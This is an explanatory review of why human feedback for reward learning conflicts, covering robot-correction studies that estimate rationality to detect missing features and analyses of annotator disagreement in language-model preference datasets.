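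These scores rely on each person reading many sentences and many people reading each sentence. The hospital's feedback lacks this overlap, so the scores can't distinguish an unusual ward worker from an unusual pair of paths.

Overlap doesn't remove every ambiguity. A lone reader with a good reason to disagree may look like a careless one. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that the causes can also interact. An ambiguous sentence may divide people by background, so that both the sentence and the readers contribute to the disagreement. Chew and colleagues found that certain pairs of annotators were more likely to accept each other's explanations. This could mean that the pairs shared a point of view, but the researchers warn that a shared shortcut or the same training could produce the same pattern.

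### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

Some causes can't be identified even with unlimited observation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

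"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. For any reward, there is a planner (a rule that turns rewards into behaviour) that ignores the reward and produces exactly what the person did. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour can't resolve the problem.

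Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such strange planners either. If we reverse the reward in any plausible explanation and pair it with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour is unchanged, and the new explanation is only slightly longer. For instance, the ward worker may have made the same correction because they want a slow robot with little clearance and chose well, or because they want a fast one with plenty of clearance and chose badly.

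They also argue that some absurd explanations are simpler than the true one, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. This claim is less certain because it depends on which languages are reasonable for measuring simplicity and on a qualitative argument that human biases are complicated. Even without it, the reversed reward is enough to cause trouble.

An observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions to escape the problem. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, such as "people usually choose what they prefer." Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

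A method can estimate preferences and mistakes together if it assumes enough about both. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models by allowing for specific departures from ideal choice, including lapses, a tendency to repeat earlier actions and planning only one step ahead. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still recover the wrong rewards if the assumption used to identify the rewards is false.

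Changing the situation may reveal more than watching. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail. Suppose the user overlooks half of all successes. An option that succeeds 80 per cent of the time then seems to succeed 40 per cent of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user for whom every option really succeeds half as often. Someone who sees the choices alone can only guess which user made them.

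Biechy and colleagues then let the observer force an option to fail many times in a row. An unbiased user learns to avoid the option, but a user with strong confirmation bias who is already confident in it explains away the failures and keeps choosing it. The same intervention doesn't identify a user who overlooks successes, because that user sees failures accurately and so responds to them as an unbiased user would.

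### Tests that separate the causes

The analyst could dry the floor and let the robot take the original path again. The weights (1, 1, 3) predict that the ward worker will now leave the robot alone, because the faster path with more clearance scores 2 higher. If the ward worker wants the robot to move slowly and stay close for unloading, they should correct it again. The analyst could also check for a wrong label by asking the ward worker to compare recordings of the two paths.

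The table gives the result to expect if each cause acts alone.

| Cause | Same person, asked again | Other people, same question | More specific test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Usually gives the opposite answer | Mostly give the opposite answer | The person rejects the recorded answer | Correct or remove the label |
| Ambiguous instruction | May switch between readings | Split | Clearer wording brings the answers together | Rewrite the instruction and ask again |
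| Missing feature | Gives the same answer | Mostly give the same answer | The answer changes when only that feature changes | Measure the feature and refit the reward |
| Wrong model of choice | Gives the same answer in the same circumstances | Often make the same choice | The answer changes when people learn what the model assumed they knew | Change the model |
| Real difference in wants | Gives the same answer | Split, perhaps by role | The split survives clearer wording, and people give different aims as reasons | Represent both groups or decide openly between them |
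| No settled preference | Often changes the answer | Split | The answer depends on wording or order, or the person accepts "no preference" | Record a tie or leave the answer out |

The first two tests alone cannot separate several of the causes. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that if people disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably have different points of view. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor. The researchers tested this by asking 16 people to label 200 disputed items twice, two weeks apart. On average, people repeated their own answer only 74 per cent of the time.

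Two researchers then classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the classifications did not match the predicted patterns. The proposal failed this test, but the result is not decisive, because the study was small and the two researchers often disagreed about the classifications. On one of the four tasks, their agreement was barely better than chance.

Rewording an instruction can help when repeating it doesn't, because someone who has settled on one reading of an unclear instruction will give the same answer every time, just like someone with a firm preference. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) also recommends letting annotators say that an item can't be annotated. This separates an unclear instruction from an item that contains too little information for better instructions to help, such as a recording that never shows the floor.

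Researchers can check for a wrong model of choice by watching people pursue a known goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that used such tasks to estimate how reliably people choose and what they believe about their surroundings. The hospital could ask the ward worker to steer the robot to a marked spot as quickly as possible. If the worker takes a strange route, an unusual goal is unlikely to be the reason.

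Asking for reasons can reveal that there was no disagreement. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set about toxic comments, sorted their own disagreements by cause. Their original answers matched exactly on 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted as agreement any differing answers they accepted as equally correct, agreement was at least 72 per cent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but valid interpretations.

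People's explanations aren't always reliable, however. In the data Chew and colleagues analysed, annotators departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous items, yet were less likely to reject their own labels on them. They may have had good reasons for those labels, or found it easy to defend whatever they had chosen. Explanations are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them. Using them requires assuming that people usually know their reasons and report them honestly.

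A review should include some undisputed items too. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators re-rated 220 heavily disputed texts and 30 with little or moderate disagreement, then discussed their ratings in interviews. Without such controls, an analyst can't tell whether people changed their minds because an item was difficult or because their ratings drift on everything.

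### Consistent feedback can still be wrong

None of these tests would run if the feedback never conflicted. Suppose the hospital's software swaps the preferred and rejected runs in every comparison. The reversed versions of c1, c2 and c4 fit the weights (−1, −1), with leads of 1, 1 and 2. The robot would learn to dawdle close to people, and no contradiction would appear. Reversing every statement in a consistent set gives another consistent set, because the original weights with their signs flipped satisfy it.

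Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators may also agree because they all misunderstand a concept or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines reduced disagreement without improving quality, because they forced people into choices they might not have thought valid. For example, one set of guidelines treated locations as permanent, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving "the nation's capital" counted as saying she was located there.

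People may also give the same answer for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found this in about 13 per cent of its data. Two staff members might both prefer a slow run, one because it is quieter and the other because it looks safer. They would agree until the robot had to choose between a quiet run and a safe one.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a study that sorted television programmes by their level of violence. The researchers worked hard to get the coders to agree and succeeded, yet the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. Comparing the coders with each other could not have exposed this problem, but asking a few viewers probably would have.

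## Can a contradiction show that the reward omits something people care about?

A missing feature was one of the six possible explanations for the ward worker's correction. A robot can check for this by testing whether any reward it can represent makes the person's behaviour look sensible. If none does, the person may care about something the reward leaves out. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this check into a seven-joint robot arm and tested it with people.

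### Estimating how well any reward fits

Learning methods usually fix β, the number that measures how reliably a person picks the higher-scoring option. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. If a behaviour has features f, their choice model (written here with rewards instead of costs) is

P(f | w, β) = e^(β w·f) / Σ e^(β w·f′),

where the sum covers every behaviour f′ that the person could have chosen. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. At β = 0 the person chooses at random.

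The robot holds a joint belief b(w, β), which is a probability for every combination of weights and β. After each demonstration or correction, it updates the belief:

new b(w, β) ∝ P(f | w, β) × old b(w, β),

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. All the weight vectors have length 1. Otherwise the robot could double w and halve β without changing any probability, and the size of β would mean nothing.

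The robot raises a flag if the most likely β is below a threshold for every set of weights w. A low β for one w may only mean that those weights are wrong, but a low β for all of them means that no available reward explains what the person did.

Suppose the arm carries a cup too high and a person pushes it down towards the table, but distance to the table isn't one of the robot's features. No weights on the other features give the person a reason to push, so the push looks random and β is low under every w. A robot with a fixed β would treat the push as evidence about the features it does have and change their weights.

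The same calculation can be run on the hospital feedback. For each direction of w, find the β that makes the answers most probable, then take the highest of these values:

| Feedback | Highest best-fitting β |
|---|---|
| Any one of c1, c2 and c3 | Unlimited |
| Any two of c1, c2 and c3 | Unlimited |
| c1, c2 and c3 together | 0 |
| All four statements | About 0.6 |
| c3 alone, if no weight may be negative | 0 |

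Any one or two of the first three statements leave β without an upper limit, but all three together drive it to 0 in every direction. This matches the earlier result that their best Bradley–Terry fit was the indifferent reward. In this example, joint inconsistency shows up as an upper limit on β.

Bobu and colleagues describe the same pattern as a fundamental limit of their approach. A person may want something that the robot can't represent, but each input may still fit some available reward fairly well, so the robot mistakes the missing feature for slight noise. It takes a lot of varied input to show that no single reward explains everything, and even more when the rewards are more flexible.

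### Demonstrations on a real arm

Twelve people guided the robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's reward had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. Its belief covered 19 sets of non-negative weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The robot compared each demonstration with 1,500 computer-generated paths, so a single demonstration provided many comparisons and could raise the flag by itself.

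The researchers told people what to aim for, so they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature.

| Aim | Did the robot have the feature? | One demonstration | All 12 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the right weights in 10 of 12 cases | Right weights, with β about 1 |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for all weights | Even lower β |
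| The same, from a different starting position | No | High β on "avoid the laptop" for some, low β for others | Fairly low β, with a slight lean towards "avoid the laptop" |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Right weights, with fairly high β |

The first two rows show the method working as intended, but the other two show it failing in opposite ways. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot explained these paths using the wrong feature, with high confidence, and did not flag a problem. The remaining people took paths that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence when it combined all 12. Varied feedback can therefore reveal a missing feature that would go unnoticed in some individual demonstrations.

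In the table task, the robot had the right feature but still could not explain individual demonstrations well. The feature measured closeness to the table along the whole path, so the best path drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is more natural but scores poorly under that definition.

### Corrections and the user study

Updating the full belief is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut for corrections. They compare the person's push, u, with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, u*. The estimate is

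β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of joints the person can push on and λ sets how much effort matters. Wasted effort lowers β.

To simplify, suppose lowering the cup takes a downward push with a force of 3. If the person also pushes sideways with a force of 1, and the sideways push changes none of the robot's features, the squared effort is 10 and the excess is 1. If the sideways force is 4 instead, the squared effort is 25 and the excess is 16, so β is one-sixteenth as large. If the robot has no feature for height, even the downward push counts as wasted effort.

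Another 12 people tested this measure by making single corrections to the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. The researchers then reanalysed the same pushes with and without the relevant feature. β was significantly higher when the robot had that feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017) and stayed close to 0 when it didn't. The researchers used these results to calibrate the robot so that it changed its weights less when a low β suggested that its features couldn't explain a push.

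They compared this robot with one that had a fixed β and learned fully from every push. In the user study, 12 new participants used both methods, in random order, without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The participants saw the faulty path and the desired one before pushing.

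The main measure was regret, the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001), and the weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, estimating β made no significant difference to regret (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did no measurable harm. In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

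The study supports using β to limit the damage from a correction the robot can't explain. But a robot without a feature for the cup's angle still can't learn that the person wanted the cup held upright. The shortcut also estimates β separately for each push, so if several people each push efficiently but in ways that no single reward can satisfy, every β could be high and the conflict would go unnoticed.

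### Why a low β has two meanings

A low β could also mean that the person was careless. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) use the same number to measure how noisy a person's choices are, and fit it separately for each kind of feedback. They find that overestimating people's reliability can badly damage the learned reward. They treat a low β as a reason to give the feedback less weight, whereas Bobu and colleagues treat it as a reason to doubt the features.

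A low β alone can't show whether a person is answering at random or cares about something the reward omits. Suppose one ward worker always chooses the run that stays off wet floors, and wet floors are equally common on fast and slow runs and on runs with high and low clearance. A colleague answers at random. To a robot that measures only speed and clearance, both people seem to answer at random, and with enough answers both get a β near 0. Repeating the same questions would distinguish them, because only the first worker would answer consistently.

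Bobu and colleagues' results contain the same ambiguity. The robot had the right feature, but combining the 12 laptop demonstrations still lowered the peak β from about 100 for a good single demonstration to about 1, because two people had passed too close to the laptop. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, as when people lowered the cup gradually.

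The right response to a contradiction depends on its cause. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while one doing its own task nearby could ignore corrections it can't explain. It is sensible for the robot to ignore an accidental bump, but if it ignores a worker who is steering it off a wet floor, it discards its only evidence that wet floors matter.

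### Asking about features the robot already has

One β for the whole person also hides differences between features, since somebody may control the cup's angle carefully while paying little attention to the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore give each feature its own β:

P(f | w, β) ∝ e^(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + …).

If β₁ is close to 0, the first feature has almost no effect on the probabilities, whatever its weight w₁. The demonstrations then can't show whether the person was indifferent to the feature or didn't attend to it.

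Their method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If a nurse's ten runs all have a clearance close to 2 but their speeds range from 1 to 4, the nurse was probably controlling clearance and not speed. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then compares each remaining feature's variation with simulations in which a demonstrator either attends to that feature or ignores it. Finally, it names the uncertain feature and requests new demonstrations that focus on it.

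In simulation, the robot generally recovered the reward faster with these targeted requests than with requests about randomly chosen features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was unsure about. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the learned reward's score, on a scale where 1 is the range from the worst test path to the best.

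| Request | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The improvement is small, and it came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot relied on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for the rest. Without this weighting, the change was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature still matters, because otherwise the robot can't assume that people attended to it. When the robot only showed its behaviour, people often misidentified the problem.

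The request was meant to resolve the robot's uncertainty about distance to the laptop, but its ambiguity introduced another uncertainty. When told what the robot was uncertain about, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as possible. Their demonstrations changed the weight on distance in opposite directions.

The same researchers later replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu sort the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they taught poorly and those that are irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the poorly taught ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the pairs of paths that should be most informative to compare. These pairs tend to differ on the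 poorly taught features.

Across 20 simulated set-ups, this method scored 13.0 per cent higher than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a task where the demonstrations had taught two features poorly.

Twelve people then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. They did this with the standard and the corrected starting belief, each with and without an explanation of which feature to focus on. Both the corrected belief and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also reduced the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100.

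Focusing on one feature has a drawback, however. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the benefit of explanations peaked early and then declined. People who consider only the distance to the laptop don't show how much of another feature they would give up for it. In the hospital, asking staff to judge clearance alone would show that they want more of it, but not how much speed they would give up to get it.

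Both user studies gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so they tested how to ask about a poorly taught feature, not whether the robot could identify one with real people. The second method depends heavily on that diagnosis, because if the robot wrongly marks a feature as poorly taught, it throws away a good estimate and has to learn it again.

More importantly, both methods can only detect weak teaching of features the robot already has, because they measure variation only within a list of candidate features. If the robot has no way to measure wet floors, neither method can detect that people taught it poorly about them.

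### Adding a feature that is absent

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for a new feature when β is low. The person guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop outwards. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls along each path. The robot adds this feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then learns from the original correction again.

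Explaining the correction is weak evidence that the new feature is the right one, since many features could explain it, as the wet-floor repair of c3 did. For example, dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge and lengthen its path. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, separate such explanations by keeping the robot's motion fixed while the person moves objects. They tested this with a laptop beside a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid. When only the arm moved in the training examples, none of their models learned that the laptop was what mattered. When the laptop moved instead, one model came close to the true feature. The researchers made all the examples themselves, so we don't yet know how well other people could use the method.

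People can also say what is missing. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model takes a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and checks whether the robot's existing features capture it. If they don't, the model proposes a new feature and writes code to measure it. It can also broaden a feature from laptops to all electronics, or remove one that no longer matters. In a simulated navigation task that needed all three kinds of change, this method scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features. Participants in a 12-person study also thought the method understood their intentions better.

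This approach doesn't need a contradiction or an estimate of β, because the person's words identify the feature directly. But it relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say works for widely shared preferences and fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. The features behind those personal or counterintuitive preferences may be the ones a robot is most likely to lack, since its designers can list the common ones themselves.

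## How much disagreement in language-model preference data is labelling error?

Chatbot developers collect preferences from hundreds of annotators, who typically read a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. When annotators disagree, developers often keep the majority's choice and discard the rest, which treats every minority answer as a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the disagreements in two large data sets and concluded that most came from unclear prompts or differences in taste.

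### What annotators disagree about

In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between the two scores gives the preference. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

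Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as divided if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators thought one response was significantly better while others thought the other was significantly better.

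The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to about 160 per cent.

| Class | What people differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
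| Style | Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A fault in one of the responses | 14% | 24% |

One unclear prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one response, the chatbot described itself as a reliable server, and in the other it displayed a command line and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so an annotator could prefer either response without making a mistake.

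The last row comes closest to measuring labelling error, but it counts faults in the responses. An annotator who overlooks a false statement has made a mistake, while one who notices it and still prefers the response may only care less about it, so the row could overstate the number of wrong labels. It could also understate the number, because misclicks can't be detected from the text and have no category.

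The researchers built the categories from only 100 divided pairs per data set, so a share of 14 per cent in the sample could easily be 9 or 22 per cent in the full data set. They then checked their agreement with each other on another 50 pairs. It was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A larger problem is that the researchers looked for reasons for disagreement only in pairs where people disagreed, and did not use pairs where everybody agreed as controls. The two responses may, for example, differ in length just as often in those pairs.

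Ordinary mistakes could also produce this much disagreement. Suppose one response in every pair is better and each of four annotators independently picks the wrong one 12 per cent of the time. The annotators would then disagree on about 40 per cent of pairs, close to the figure for MultiPref. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to ask the same people again, as in the earlier calculation of error rates. The study gives good evidence that people often had a reason to disagree, but weaker evidence that this reason caused the disagreement.

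All of these conflicts are between people who judged the same pair, so the study measures disagreement on single items and can't show how common joint inconsistency is.

### What reward models and model judges do with divided pairs

In principle, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every annotator's answer should give nearly equal rewards to two responses that split annotators evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on each data set and evaluating them on 500 other pairs. The detection score below is the chance that a model rates a strongly divided pair as more divided than one where annotators agreed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher reward to the response an annotator chose.

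| Reward model | MultiPref detection | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 66.3% | 0.482 | 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 64.8% | 0.489 | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Probabilities for scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.648 | 65.9% |

The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on all the labels. They scored one response above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, so a chatbot trained on these rewards would learn one side's preference as firmly as if everyone shared it.

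Even an accurate lead of zero could mean either that people are evenly split or that they are generally indifferent. The mean-and-variance model therefore also predicts how much opinions of each response will vary, and flags a pair when this spread is large compared with the difference between the average rewards. The model in the last row predicts how likely each score from 1 to 5 is, and treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. Both models detect division better than chance, but a model that scores 0.648 still makes many mistakes.

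Developers also use language models to judge responses. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner about as often when annotators were divided (73.8 per cent of pairs) as when they agreed on a winner (73.1 per cent). The judge could declare ties, and when most annotators had called a tie, it picked a winner for only 42.6 per cent of pairs.

This matters for chatbots that follow a consistent policy on contested requests. In divided cases where one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. The researchers also used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on a model judge. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply, and the judge always favoured complying. In six others, a chatbot asked what the user meant, and that response lost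 five times.

### Answers that may not be preferences

Both supporters and critics of majority voting usually assume that each annotator had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have none. Their argument draws on survey research such as Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

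Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types:

| Type | What produces the answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but must answer | The answer changes widely when repeated | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | The answer changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
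| Measurement artefact | The task fails, for example because the annotator didn't read the response | The rating makes no sense | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps not a fully formed one | The answer is stable | Train on it, and represent different views |

Four tests have been proposed for detecting labelling error. An analyst can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two responses, or check whether a person takes the same position on different items about the same value. None of these would catch someone who consistently reads the instruction differently from others, for example by taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive rather than informative.

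The researchers applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful a prompt was, both on scales of about 100 points. To find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, a program converted each prompt into a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points.

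| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of ratings compared | 683 | 673 |
| Differing by at least 15 points | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from the last row that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent. But if half the PRISM annotators had rates of 56.4 per cent or more and the overall rate was only 19.9 per cent, that half supplied at most about 35 per cent of the pairs. Many of their individual rates may therefore rest on very few ratings.

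### Are similar prompts similar enough?

Suppose every rating is within 7 points of the response's true score. Two ratings of the same response that differ by 15 points are then inconsistent, because no score is within 7 points of both. Two different responses can have different true scores, so their ratings conflict only if we also assume that the responses deserve nearly equal scores. Here, that assumption comes from the similarity measure, and the annotators did not agree to it.

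In PRISM, 135 of the 136 gaps involved identical prompts, but only 65 involved identical responses, which were what people were rating. In the other 71, the annotator may just have thought that one response was better. Of the 65 gaps with identical responses, 44 also had both responses coming from the same model.

Identical text may deserve different ratings in different conversations. For example, one annotator gave ratings of 90 and 59 to the same reply, which agreed to change the subject during a discussion of slavery. The reply could be tactful or evasive depending on what came before it.

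The 44 remaining cases are much better evidence of instability. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated an accurate answer about geocaching 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

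This classification depends heavily on what the annotators were rating. A case counted as a non-attitude if the content seemed to offer no basis for a preference, and as a constructed preference if the content could reasonably be judged in several ways. The finding that every gap on a generic exchange was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from the definition. A slip with the rating scale could produce the same numbers. The researchers reply that inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks, but attentive people can occasionally slip too.

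PluriHarms compared ratings from 100 people on only seven pairs of prompts, and its analysis found only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, so a 15-point gap in ratings could be correct. The overall rate of 35.7 per cent includes such gaps. It also doesn't match the detailed results, which imply about 255 gaps of more than 15 points in the expected direction on those four pairs alone, although the reported total for all seven pairs is 240.

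On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7 per cent by more than 30. On the other four pairs, people rated the milder prompt at least 15 points more harmful about 8 per cent of the time. These figures are more informative than the overall rate, but it's hard to generalise from so few prompts.

Even when two prompts are equivalent, it can be unclear why an annotator rated them differently. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would see the same danger in both, but someone who knows little about reactors might read the second as a request to generate more electricity. Better information could correct such a misunderstanding.

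### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

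If inconsistency were only random error, it should not favour lenient ratings so strongly. But the scale could create part of this pattern. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room for gaps of 15 points and will look consistent. Removing inconsistent people could therefore favour severe judges, whether or not their judgements are better.

The 18.6 per cent figure shows that the choice of annotators matters, but it isn't an error rate. If five people split three to two, removing two from the majority reverses the result even if all five answered carefully. Removing people at random would also change some results. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

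### The same people in a different format

Disagreement may also depend on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses. Two students judged each pair. Both of them rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two responses directly. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

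Agreement between students was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, but they disagreed about different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. About 10 per cent of the ratings and 13 per cent of the comparisons were ambiguous, but few items were ambiguous in both formats. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means the sets are identical. Unrelated sets of those sizes would overlap by roughly 0.11 to 0.15, depending on how single ratings are matched to pairs.

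The students also disagreed with themselves. Their ratings implied the same preference as their direct comparison only 60 per cent of the time. In 28 per cent of cases, they had a preference in one format and a tie in the other, and in 12 per cent they preferred opposite responses. Students therefore agreed with themselves across formats about as often as two different students agreed on the same direct comparison, which was 59 per cent of the time.

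The 12 per cent are a case of joint inconsistency between feedback channels. If someone rates response A above response B but then picks B in a direct comparison, no reward fits both answers, although the answers within each format may be consistent. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled all four judgements from both formats on the ambiguous comparisons, agreement rose from strongly negative to about zero, so there was still no clear label.

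They conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the items. The experiment supports this only partly, because nobody answered in the same format twice. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues discussed earlier, people repeated their own labels only 74 per cent of the time when the task stayed the same, so some of the change between formats is probably ordinary instability. With only two students per pair, one changed answer can also decide whether an item counts as ambiguous.

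Several language models also labelled the items. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, but the models and the students were split on largely different items, with an overlap below 0.07. A developer therefore couldn't have used disagreement between these models to find the items that divide people. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so this may not hold for current ones.

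### Correcting labels with a trusted reward model

Some developers try to find and reverse wrong labels automatically. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe a system that cleaned 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. The first stage covered up to about a million pairs, in eight rounds:

1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, how objective and controversial it is, and what a good response needs.
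2. Annotators carefully label a small set of pairs. They can use search engines and language models, and must check facts and whether code works.
3. A reward model trained on the labels collected so far predicts the annotators' choices, which shows where it is wrong or unsure.
4. The system finds similar pairs that nobody has verified. Several language models then relabel them, guided by examples from the annotators.

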